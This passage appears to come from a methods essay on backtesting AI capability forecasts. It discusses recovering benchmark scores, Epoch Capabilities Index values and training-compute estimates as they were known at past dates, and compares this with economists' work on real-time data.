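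Web archives save copies of pages at irregular intervals. If a score is missing from one copy and present in the next, its knowledge date lies between the dates of the two copies. The later date is safer for a backtest, since the earlier one could let in a score that nobody had yet seen. The tester can repeat the test with the earlier date to see whether the choice changes the result. If a leaderboard loads its table from a separate file, the archived page often contains only an empty frame.

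Dated releases of a whole dataset are the best source, provided the old files are still available. A list of changes is a poor substitute. For example, Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its database of AI models has entries from June 2024 and May 2025 that cover documentation, column order and the definitions of some fields. One entry redefines the confidence field in terms of 90% intervals, which is useful to know when comparing two copies of the database but can't be used to recover any old values.

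Updates to a live page replace the earlier version. Epoch generates its list of benchmarks from the index's settings, so the list always matches the latest fit. In June 2026 the overview page still gave a total of 41 benchmarks, and by September Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59. Without saved copies, nobody could tell when most of them were added. Scores from closed leaderboards, whose test questions are secret, are even harder to restore. Outsiders can't rerun an old model on them, and neither can the people who run the leaderboard once the developer has withdrawn the model.

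Ahmed warns that the earliest value in an archive may not be the first one published, because a series may have been revised several times before the archive added it. The same applies to a leaderboard whose first saved copy dates from a year after its launch. It is better to record the scores in that copy as "first seen" on its date than to treat them as the originals.

### Corrected questions and moving ratings

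FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much a correction can change. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version and in 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest group. It released a corrected version, v2, in June 2026. For models with scores on both versions, the index uses only v2. For models with only a v1 score, Epoch rescales the score so that the highest attainable result becomes 100%:

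$$y' = \frac{y}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is the share of faulty problems. An earlier table from Epoch AI has GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, at 19% on Tiers 1–3. With $e = 0.43$ this becomes 33%.

A forecaster in late 2025 had the 19% score and no reason to divide it by 0.57, so the backtest has to use 19% too. Before looking at the results, the tester should also choose which version of the benchmark to score the forecast against, because the same forecast could fail on one version and succeed on the other. Suppose the forecaster predicted that the best model would reach 60% on Tiers 1–3 within a year. That was practically impossible on v1, where Epoch's own rescaling implies a maximum of 57%, but it could easily happen on v2.

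Errors can also make scores too high, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A backtest set in 2025 should still use the old scores as inputs, since those were the scores people saw. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* measure how many of the bugs the agents had really fixed, and a tester can report that as a second result.

The discovery of a flaw in a benchmark also has a knowledge date, which is when the flaw became public. A backtest can fairly drop the benchmark only for forecast origins on or after that date. A forecaster at an earlier origin would have used the benchmark, so leaving it out because of a later audit gives the backtest cleaner data than anyone had at the time.

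Elo ratings can change without any correction, because new votes and new rivals can move the rating of a model that has not changed. Adding 50 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate the same, but it would ruin a backtest that mixed ratings from before and after the change. The tester therefore needs the whole table from a single date, and it is better to forecast the gap between two named models than the rating of one. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of its index because, according to its *FAQ*, a benchmark must have scores between 0 and 1.

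### The index that re-estimates every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the hardest of these series to restore, because each new edition can change every value in it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

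$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of different capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 on that scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

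Epoch can't measure capability, difficulty or slope directly, so it estimates them all together from the table of scores. The original paper did this by least squares for 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The current version is Bayesian. It produces a range of plausible values for each model and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. If $\mu$ is the expected score on benchmark $b$, the standard deviation around it is

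$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is a noise level that the model also learns from the data. A new batch of scores can therefore change both how hard a benchmark appears and how much weight it gets.

This is why an old model's estimated capability can change even though nobody has tested it again. Suppose a new benchmark comes out and no model scores more than 5%. The scores show that the benchmark is hard but give little idea of how hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Once stronger models score 40% or 60%, the difficulty estimate becomes more reliable, and the estimated capability of every model tested on the benchmark may shift slightly.

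The scale also needs a fixed zero and unit, because predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every $C$ and $D$, or if you multiply every $C$ and $D$ by some number and divide every slope by it. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so no forecaster before then could have stated a forecast on the index's scale.

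The upper anchor has changed slightly since the launch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Epoch now assigns 150 to a combined version of GPT-5 that takes the best score from any setting on each benchmark. If the combined version is stronger than the medium setting, each index point represents a larger gain than it did at launch. Someone who compared a value from each edition could mistake this change in scale for a slowdown in progress.

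The paper makes it possible to check how much of a revision comes from the scale. Its main fit uses data from 2023 onward, and an appendix adds about 100 older scores. The right-hand columns below put both fits on a common scale, with GPT-4 at 0 and GPT-5 at 100:

| Model | Capability, main fit | Capability, older data added | Position, main fit | Position, older data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
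| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5 drops by 0.04, about four weeks of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. But the relative positions stay the same to within rounding, so nearly all of the revision was a change of unit. Later editions of the public index also seem to differ very little. Epoch AI scored o1 at 142.3 in the edition it used to study the 2024 acceleration, and at 142.7 by September 2026, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the difference is about ten days of progress, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

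A backtest can use the same device. The tester picks two models, $A$ and $B$, that had scores at the origin and states the forecast as a position relative to them:

$$P = \frac{C - C_A}{C_B - C_A}.$$

The outcome then comes from a later fit, expressed relative to the same two models. These models should have scores that are far apart. In September 2024 an obvious pair would have been GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.60 and 1.81 in the paper's main fit. On a scale where GPT-4 is 0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 1, o3 is at 4.3. If a later fit raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.02, o3 would fall to 4.0 without any change in its own score. Claude 2, at 1.40, would make a better lower anchor.

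The index excludes models with too little data, and the rule for this has changed. The paper dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current method requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjusting for guessing and known errors, because scores near the ends of the scale are little help in estimating a model's ability. A model may therefore enter the index months after its release, once someone has run enough tests. It could also enter or leave because the rule changed. Coverage is also uneven because Epoch prioritizes frontier models.

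Models from before 2023 have moved in and out of the list in this way. The current list excludes them because they have too few scores, but Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for a study of long-run trends and warned that the early values were very uncertain. Those values could help describe the past, but a backtest with an origin in 2022 that used them as inputs would be relying almost entirely on hindsight for those inputs.

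### A cut-off in September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested one earlier cut-off. They fitted a line to the frontier models released up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line was slightly too low, and lower still when they included models from before 2023. They attribute this to reasoning models, which arrived that month and included every model that later raised the frontier.

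They chose the date for this reason and call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". That makes it a useful stress test, and it counts in the paper's favour that they looked for the place where their method would do worst. But a single date chosen for its difficulty can't show how large the error usually is.

The paper also uses a truncated-data backtest. It describes cutting the trend line at September 2024, but not re-estimating the capabilities from the scores available then. Of the 39 benchmarks in the paper's tables, 17 were released after 1 September 2024, including FrontierMath, SimpleBench, Terminal-Bench and several others that are good at separating strong models. An index built in September 2024 could have used at most 22 of the benchmarks, with fewer scores on each. It is hard to guess which way this would have moved the forecast, and only a new fit could show it.

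The paper's alarm for sudden accelerations also needs to be tested on benchmark scores restored to a past date. It fits two straight lines joined at a breakpoint and flags an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On the real data, it puts the break in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the threshold. In simulated data, the method detected a doubling within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration.

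None of this shows that the alarm would have worked in 2024, because the fit to real data used everything up to 2025. To find out, a tester would have to rebuild the index for each month from early 2024 and note when the ratio of slopes first became large. The tester should also count how often the ratio had become large before and then fallen back as new scores came in.

### Benchmarks that nobody had yet

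A tester who knows when each benchmark was released can easily remove the later ones from a backtest. It is harder to restore the benchmarks that people used at the time and have since forgotten.

Ho and colleagues write that Epoch's benchmark collection prioritizes tests that capture economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are widely used. These criteria suit the tracking of current models, but they mean that later models' scores affect which tests stay on the list. Epoch's list of September 2026, about a year later than the paper's, omits five of the paper's benchmarks: CommonSenseQA 2, the Factorio learning environment, LiveBench, OSUniverse and VideoMME. It includes two others, Terminal-Bench and WeirdML, only in newer versions.

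Suppose ten benchmarks came out in 2023, and models improved quickly on six of them and hardly at all on the other four. By 2026, researchers still run the six but have mostly stopped running the four. A backtest that uses today's leaderboards will show that scores rose quickly nearly everywhere, and a rule that always predicts a fast rise will look excellent, even though a forecaster in 2023 did not know which six benchmarks to pick.

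Benchmarks made after the forecast origin introduce a related bias. Their designers usually want questions that current models can't answer, so older models score close to zero almost by design. When testers later run a 2023 model on a 2025 benchmark, the scores start near zero and rise steeply, partly because of when the designers wrote the questions.

The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter more than the small revisions to individual models. Ho and colleagues fitted their index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. So the selection alone could change the trend by about a fifth in either direction. The benchmarks missing at a past origin are the newest and mostly the hardest, so removing them could have a larger effect than removing a random subset.

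A tester can reduce this problem by choosing benchmarks with a rule that uses only what was known at each origin. One possible rule is to include every benchmark that had public scores from at least five developers by then. The backtest then has to follow each one to the target date, including those that fell out of use. If a benchmark has no later scores, the tester can compute the result twice, once assuming no improvement and once assuming that models reached the maximum score. If the two results differ a lot, the surviving data are too incomplete to determine the answer.

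For some questions, no suitable benchmark existed at the time. In 2022 there was no record of how well AI agents could fix real software bugs, and reconstruction can't create one. A test that uses scores measured later may still be worth doing, but the tester should label it a truncated-data backtest.

### What economists have measured

Economists have better archives and have used them to check how much revised data affect the results. Pfarrhofer tested vector autoregressions, which forecast several series together from their recent values. The models had 3, 6 or 11 variables, with fixed or drifting coefficients, and some also used five summary measures of a much larger dataset. Pfarrhofer ran each model on the final data cut off at the forecast origin and again on the monthly vintages, about 240 for the United States and 180 for the euro area. Pfarrhofer scored both versions against the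 same outcomes, taken from the final vintage, so any difference came from the inputs.

Pfarrhofer compared the two rankings of models with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau_K = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the United States it was close to 1 for most of the period after 2010, but near zero around the 2008 recession for forecasts one quarter ahead. For the euro area one month ahead, it was negative in some periods and hovered around zero during and between the two recessions. A small model with fixed coefficients came first there on truncated data and second to last on real-time data. At a lead of one year, the rankings mostly agreed in both regions.

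Missing figures seem to explain part of the difference between the regions. Euro-area statistics come out later and less regularly, so the forecaster has to fill in more of the recent values before forecasting. The forecast ranges were also wider with real-time data, more so in the euro area. During the 2008 recession, the example model kept predicting unemployment rates that were too low when it used the data available at the time, but it followed the actual path more closely with the final data.

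The August 2026 study by Agyekum and Obese compared machine learning with the Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from current inflation and unemployment. They refitted eight models every month from 2007 onward, with leads of 3, 6 and 12 months, and used final inflation figures as the outcome in both versions. Although they found no statistically reliable difference overall, the ranking at 12 months changed a good deal. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, with the rank in brackets:

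| Model | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees in sequence) | 1.451 (1) | 1.304 (1) |
| Support vector regression (a flexible curve) | 1.667 (2) | 1.678 (2) |
| Elastic net (regression that shrinks weak predictors) | 1.771 (3) | 1.996 (5) |
| Ordinary regression on all nine predictors | 1.776 (4) | 2.170 (8) |
| Random forest | 1.801 (5) | 1.906 (3) |
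| Phillips curve | 1.938 (6) | 1.936 (4) |
| Current inflation only, with fitted coefficients | 2.015 (7) | 2.014 (6) |
| No change | 2.144 (8) | 2.141 (7) |

The ordinary regression beat the "no change" rule by 17% on revised data but lost to it on real-time data, where its error was 22% larger. The three simplest models' errors hardly changed, because those models rely on consumer prices and unemployment, which agencies revise only slightly. The regression also uses payrolls, output and the PCE price index, where agencies revise each figure ten to thirteen times on average.

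The regression's 12-month difference has a p-value of 0.32, so it could be due to chance. But the 204 forecasts at that lead cover only 17 separate years, so the test could detect only very large effects. The size of the difference is also doubtful. If changes of base year inflated the revisions to output and PCE prices, part of the difference came from mismatched units. The paper's text describes support vector regression as the weakest model at every lead, but its figures rank it second at 12 months.

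How the inflation results apply to AI depends on the forecasting rule. A straight line through the scores on one stable benchmark resembles the three simplest inflation models, so late corrections to the scores will probably do little harm to its forecasts. A rule that combines many benchmarks is closer to the ordinary regression, so its good results on present-day data are much less trustworthy.

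The agreement at a lead of one year offers limited reassurance about AI benchmarks. Pfarrhofer's US data go back to 1980, so a one-year forecast extends them only slightly. Many AI benchmarks have a history of only two or three years, and a missing or revised score near the end can change the slope of the whole trend line. AI data also resemble the euro-area data more than the US data, because scores arrive late and on no fixed schedule.

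Neither study measured the effect of using data series that didn't exist at the forecast date, which is the problem that matters most for AI. Pfarrhofer selected 99 American and 94 euro-area series with consistent coverage, and Agyekum and Obese used six well-established series. The economic results therefore probably understate the advantage that present-day data give to an AI backtest.

Ahmed proposes a test that could separate these effects. It keeps the origins and the list of available observations the same and replaces only the observations' values with later ones. So far Ahmed has run it only on synthetic data. For AI, a tester could start with scores as of each origin, then substitute the corrected values, then add scores that others measured later on the same benchmarks, and finally add the later benchmarks. The change in forecast error at each step would show how much the backtest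 gained from corrections, late testing and benchmarks that did not yet exist.

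## Restoring training-compute estimates to a past date

A benchmark score is a measurement published on a certain day, but most training-compute figures for leading AI models are outsiders' estimates, which can appear long after the model does and change when new details leak. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models that it believes took at least $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Only Inflection-2's total came directly from its developer. Eight models have no number, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

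### The two standard estimates

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can count the operations. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, counting repeats, this gives

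$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore $6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which matches Epoch's value. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them $N$ has to be the number of parameters used per token.

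The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}.$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at $1.25\times10^{14}$ operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%:

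$$2{,}500 \times (1.25\times10^{14}) \times 0.3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Large runs typically achieve 30–50% utilization, and at 50% the estimate would be $1.35\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization.

Developers who release a model's weights usually publish its size at the same time, and often the amount of training data. Closed developers tend to disclose only a few details. Google said that it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". The number of chips and the training time may leak months later, or not at all. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation and sometimes the number format. For MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers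 trained on a single V100 for a week, the unreported format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### From the first figure to the current one

The table follows five models through the public record, in FLOP:

| Model | At release | Next dated information | Epoch's list, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Withheld, March 2023 | $2.15\times10^{25}$, July 2023 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ |
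| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No total, December 2023 | $9\times10^{25}$, February 2024 (second-hand) | $5.0\times10^{25}$ |
| Claude 3 Opus | No total, March 2024 | Still no estimate, April 2024 | $1.6\times10^{25}$ |
| GPT-4.5 | No total, February 2025 | | $6.4\times10^{25}$ |
| GPT-5 | No total, August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5, September 2025 | |

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety in a passage that the reference page *GPT 4* quotes. On 11 July 2023 the investment platform Longport (2023) carried a leaked account of about $2.15\times10^{25}$ FLOP on some 25,000 A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. Another copy of the leak, *GPT-4 Tokens*, has a utilisation of 32–36%. An A100 peaks at $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations a second, so the middle of these ranges gives

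$$25{,}000 \times (3.12\times10^{14}) \times 0.34 \times 95 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.2\times10^{25}.$$

Counting operations gives a similar estimate. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4* repeats leaked figures of 13 trillion tokens and 1.8 trillion parameters, of which GPT-4 uses several hundred billion at a time. A total of $2.15\times10^{25}$ operations would require about 276 billion parameters in use, which is consistent with those figures. However, the inputs to both estimates seem to come from the same leak, so their agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the inputs are. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and data centres, later gave the same total with only about 20,000 A100s. Reaching that total in 95 days would require a utilisation of about 42%, well above the leaked range, so at least one of the hardware accounts is wrong.

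The compute total for GPT-4 has hardly changed since the leak. For a backtest, the four months before the leak matter more than the later rounding. *GPT-4* (Matuschak, 2023), a page of notes last updated on 13 July, already gave $2.1\times10^{25}$, which could come from the leak or from an earlier estimate. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't list individual values, so it can't be used to tell which. The cautious choice is to leave GPT-4's compute blank before 11 July 2023, then repeat the test with the value available from March to see if the result changes.

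Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimate has changed much more. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) predicted in August 2023 that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year, or about $1.1\times10^{26}$ using the leaked GPT-4 figure. Epoch's own estimate the following February was reportedly $9\times10^{25}$, but only second-hand sources for that figure remain. The current estimate of $5.0\times10^{25}$ is based on hardware clues and benchmark scores. It is unclear when or why the estimate fell, so a backtest with an origin in 2024 should be run with both $9\times10^{25}$ and $5.0\times10^{25}$.

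GPT-5 has no point estimate to trace. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), published seven weeks after the model came out, argues only that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. That upper limit is uncertain because GPT-4.5's own compute is uncertain. The article puts GPT-4.5's pre-training cost at around $200 million for illustration, and a note suggests a total slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At 40% utilisation and $2 per hour for an H100 chip, the typical price in Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending, $200 million buys about $1.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP and $500 million about $3.6\times10^{26}$. These are roughly two and six times the value on Epoch's list.

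### Recovering older copies

Compute estimates, like benchmark scores, need both a release date and a knowledge date. The record should also include the estimation method, because an estimate can change when a better method replaces a guess, even though the model is the same.

Two older Epoch publications partly show which compute estimates were available in 2024. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models with estimates above $10^{23}$ FLOP as of 5 April 2024, and another 86 that might belong there but had no confirmed training details. An archived copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), updated on 22 October, lists 127 models in the first group and 94 in the second, and still gives Claude 3 as an example of a model with unknown compute. The same page also describes all 221 models as having "known compute", so a tester who copied that line would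 overlook the 94 without estimates.

Copies on other sites can help, but their data may be older than the page. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), archived on 5 September 2025, contains Epoch data last updated on 12 March. For a forecast made in September, the data is six months out of date, and dating it to September would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed since March. Our World in Data also keeps version numbers, including one dated 15 February 2024 for a smaller set of language models. DataHub (2026) has a copy of the main database from 19 March 2026, with a column for the estimation method.

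Two other fields need restoring, the "frontier" flag and the publication date. An older version of Epoch AI's documentation defined frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release, while a later page uses the top five. It is safer to ignore the flag and rank the models again at each origin, using only the estimates public by then. Publication dates can be placeholders. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a model with a known month but no day gets the 15th, and one with only a year gets 1 July. A November model known only by year can therefore enter a backtest four months early.

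### Turning an error in FLOP into months

If frontier compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of $k$ misplaces the model on the trend by

$$\Delta t = 12\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{months}.$$

For $k=3$ and $g=5$ this is 8.2 months. Epoch labels each record by how uncertain it is, with each label standing for a 90% range:

| Label | Range | Shift if compute grows 4× a year | Shift if it grows 5× a year |
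|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 9.5 months | 8.2 months |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 19.9 months | 17.2 months |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 29.7 months | 25.6 months |

A record's label reflects the least certain of its compute, size and data figures, so it can exaggerate the doubt about compute.

Estimates of how fast training compute grows have also changed over time. Rahman and colleagues used fourfold growth a year in April 2024, while Epoch AI used fivefold in September 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a range of four to five. Pimpale and colleagues cite an older estimate in which compute doubled about every nine months, and at that rate a threefold error in compute equals about 14 months of growth. A backtest set in 2024 should convert compute errors into months using a growth rate that people believed in 2024.

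Errors near the end of a short series distort an extrapolated trend the most. Suppose six frontier models are spaced evenly over three years, compute grows fivefold a year, and the newest estimate is three times too high. A straight line fitted to the logarithms then shows growth of 6.5 times a year. One year past the last model, the line is too high by a factor of 2.3, or about six months of growth. The gap was about eight months in the original estimate, so fitting the line to six models removes only about two months of error.

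If the rule predicts benchmark scores from compute, random errors in compute also flatten the fitted line. The slope shrinks on average by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{V}{V+E},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true log-compute values and $E$ is the variance of the errors. For models spread evenly over two and a half orders of magnitude, errors at the level of Epoch's "confident" label flatten the slope by about 14%, and errors at the "likely" level by about 41%. If the estimates have improved since the origin, today's table gives a steeper and more accurate line than a forecaster could have drawn at the time.

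### When the indicator was blank

Suppose an indicator triggers once OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each trained a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. In today's table, Anthropic is the last to do so, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. But no estimate existed at the time, and Epoch's copy from that October still listed Claude 3's training compute as unknown. A backtest using today's table would therefore date the signal at least seven months before anyone could have seen it.

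In April 2024, 51% of the models on Epoch's two lists had no confirmed training compute, and by October the share was 43%. These models are less likely to be downloadable, because developers who publish weights tend to publish training details too. The largest downloadable model by training compute in April 2024 was Falcon-180B, at $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's estimate. A trend fitted only to downloadable models would have lagged the frontier by at least about a year's growth.

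Some rules need more than total training compute. Pimpale and colleagues' adjustment for small models with extra training data requires both the model's size and the amount of data. A leak about the hardware would supply a compute estimate but not those two inputs.

The data can also be missing outcomes. Rahman and colleagues predicted that the largest models would pass $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025, so the forecast looks slightly early. But the dataset covers only announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, and an undisclosed run could have passed the mark sooner.

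The number used to resolve a forecast may be too uncertain to judge a close one. Tamay (2022) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. The community forecast was $1.3\times10^{25}$, and in October 2023 the question resolved at $2.1\times10^{25}$, which was still an outside estimate. The two differ by a factor of 1.6, which is less than even Epoch's narrowest uncertainty range. The RAND Forecasting Initiative handles this better in a question about whether anyone will train a model with $10^{27}$ operations before June 2027. It set rules in advance that give priority to developers' statements, then Epoch's estimates, and then expert judgement if Epoch stops publishing them. A backtest needs a similar order of priority, plus a date on which to read the estimate.

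### What can fill the gaps, and at what cost

A tester can use intervals instead of single values for training compute. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took between $1\times10^{25}$ and $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). The tester can draw a value for each model from its interval, refit the trend, and repeat this a few thousand times. The resulting forecasts reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, but they are wide. If compute grows fivefold a year, GPT-4o's range alone spans a year of growth, and the range for the video model Sora Turbo, $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$, spans almost three. The draws should be correlated, because a tester who assumes too high a utilisation for one model has probably done the same for others, and independent draws would let those errors average out. The intervals need knowledge dates too, because an interval narrowed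 after a leak includes information that wasn't available before it.

Another option is imputation, which works backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch fits an S-curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that would have produced the score of the model in question. To do this at an origin $\tau$, the tester needs

$$\hat x_m(\tau) = \operatorname{median}_b\; g_{b,\tau}^{-1}(y_{m,b}),$$

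where $y_{m,b}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ as known at $\tau$, and $g_{b,\tau}$ is the curve fitted only to scores and compute figures public by then.

When Epoch AI left out known models one at a time and imputed their compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about six months of progress at fivefold growth per year. For DeepSeek-V2, the imputed value was 4.6 times the true one. This check used newer models to help estimate older ones. Estimates restricted to earlier data would draw on fewer models and would probably be less accurate.

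Compute values imputed from benchmark scores also can't be used to test whether compute predicts those scores. If compute is estimated from a score $y$ as $\hat x = g^{-1}(y)$, then $g(\hat x) = y$, and the curve reproduces the score exactly. Taking the median of estimates from several benchmarks reduces this circularity but does not remove it. Epoch therefore advises leaving imputed values out of analyses of how compute relates to benchmark scores. In its mid-2025 list, the estimates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are all imputed this way.

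The method also becomes less accurate over time, because developers learn to get the same score from less compute. A curve fitted to older models therefore overestimates the training compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use when answering.

The tester can easily report the share of models without a compute estimate at each forecast origin, but has to define the group of models without using compute. One workable group is the best-scoring model from each leading developer. If three of five have no estimate, the tester should report that and treat the indicator as unavailable, even if the other two give a signal. This leaves fewer usable origins, and most of the lost ones will probably be in recent years, when closed models dominate.

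The simplest option is to leave compute out, as Pimpale and colleagues did in their final forecasts because developers no longer published it for most frontier models. The capability scale by Ho and colleagues doesn't need compute either. But without it, a forecaster can't separate progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods, and may miss a slowdown in spending until it affects the scores.

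This loss may be small for the years after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models from the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. At that pace the largest run would have grown about 56-fold over that period, so even a complete record of the largest runs would have been a poor guide to which models performed best.

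## Measuring older models again

Estimates of training compute change when outsiders learn more about a model. Benchmark scores can also change when someone retests an old model with other tasks, better tools or a larger computing budget. The new score may be more accurate, but it may also reflect a way of using the model that nobody knew when it came out. A table with one score per model doesn't show which kind of score it contains.

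### Three series for the same models

The same list of models can give three different histories of AI progress:

| Series | What it contains | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Each model's score as it first appeared, with its date | What did forecasters have to work with? |
| Common setup | Scores of all the models with the same tasks, tools and budget, usually recent ones | How much more can newer models do under equal conditions? |
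| Best available | The highest score that methods public at a given date could get from each model | What could a skilled user have got out of the model at the time? |

To write down the best-available series, let $y_{m,k}$ be the score of model $m$ with method $k$, and $p_k$ the date on which that method became public. The value at date $\tau$ is

$$B_m(\tau) = \max\{\,y_{m,k} : p_k \le \tau\,\}.$$

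The best-available series dates each score by when the method was available, not by when the score was measured. If someone in 2026 runs a 2024 scaffold on a 2024 model, the result is a valid entry for 2024, but no forecaster had that number in 2024. The series is therefore useful for describing history and scoring forecasts, but only the published series can supply a forecast's inputs.

METR's published time horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 8.5 minutes, but its newer setup gives 3.6 minutes. Neither figure measures what a skilled user could have got from the model in late 2023 with the tools available then.

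Even the published series takes some care to recover. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a post in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. In January 2026, METR published a column of old estimates that gave 138, 109 and 94 minutes, each one or two minutes different. These differences are trivial, but they show that a column labelled "old" doesn't necessarily reproduce the figures people saw at the time. A current page can also contain an outdated figure. After METR updated its live page in May 2026, the Q&A section still gave GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes, more than three months after METR had raised its estimate to 214 minutes.

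### How much elicitation matters

The forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues reports two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Since the model is the same, the 29-point gap comes from the scaffold and the computation spent on each problem. By January 2026, the best leaderboard result was only 17 points above that 62.2%, with a much stronger model.

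A careless choice of start and end points can make progress look almost four times as large. The table shows the apparent gain, in percentage points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the best results published by 1 January 2026:

| Starting score | To the minimal agent's 74.4% | To the best leaderboard entry's 79.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, 33% | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Best public scaffold, 62.2% | 12.2 | 17.0 |

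The 41.4 and 17.0 figures each compare models under roughly similar elicitation, although the two simple scaffolds differ. The 46.2 figure includes gains from better elicitation as if they came from a better model. The 12.2 figure measures the newer model with weaker elicitation, so it leaves out much of the progress.

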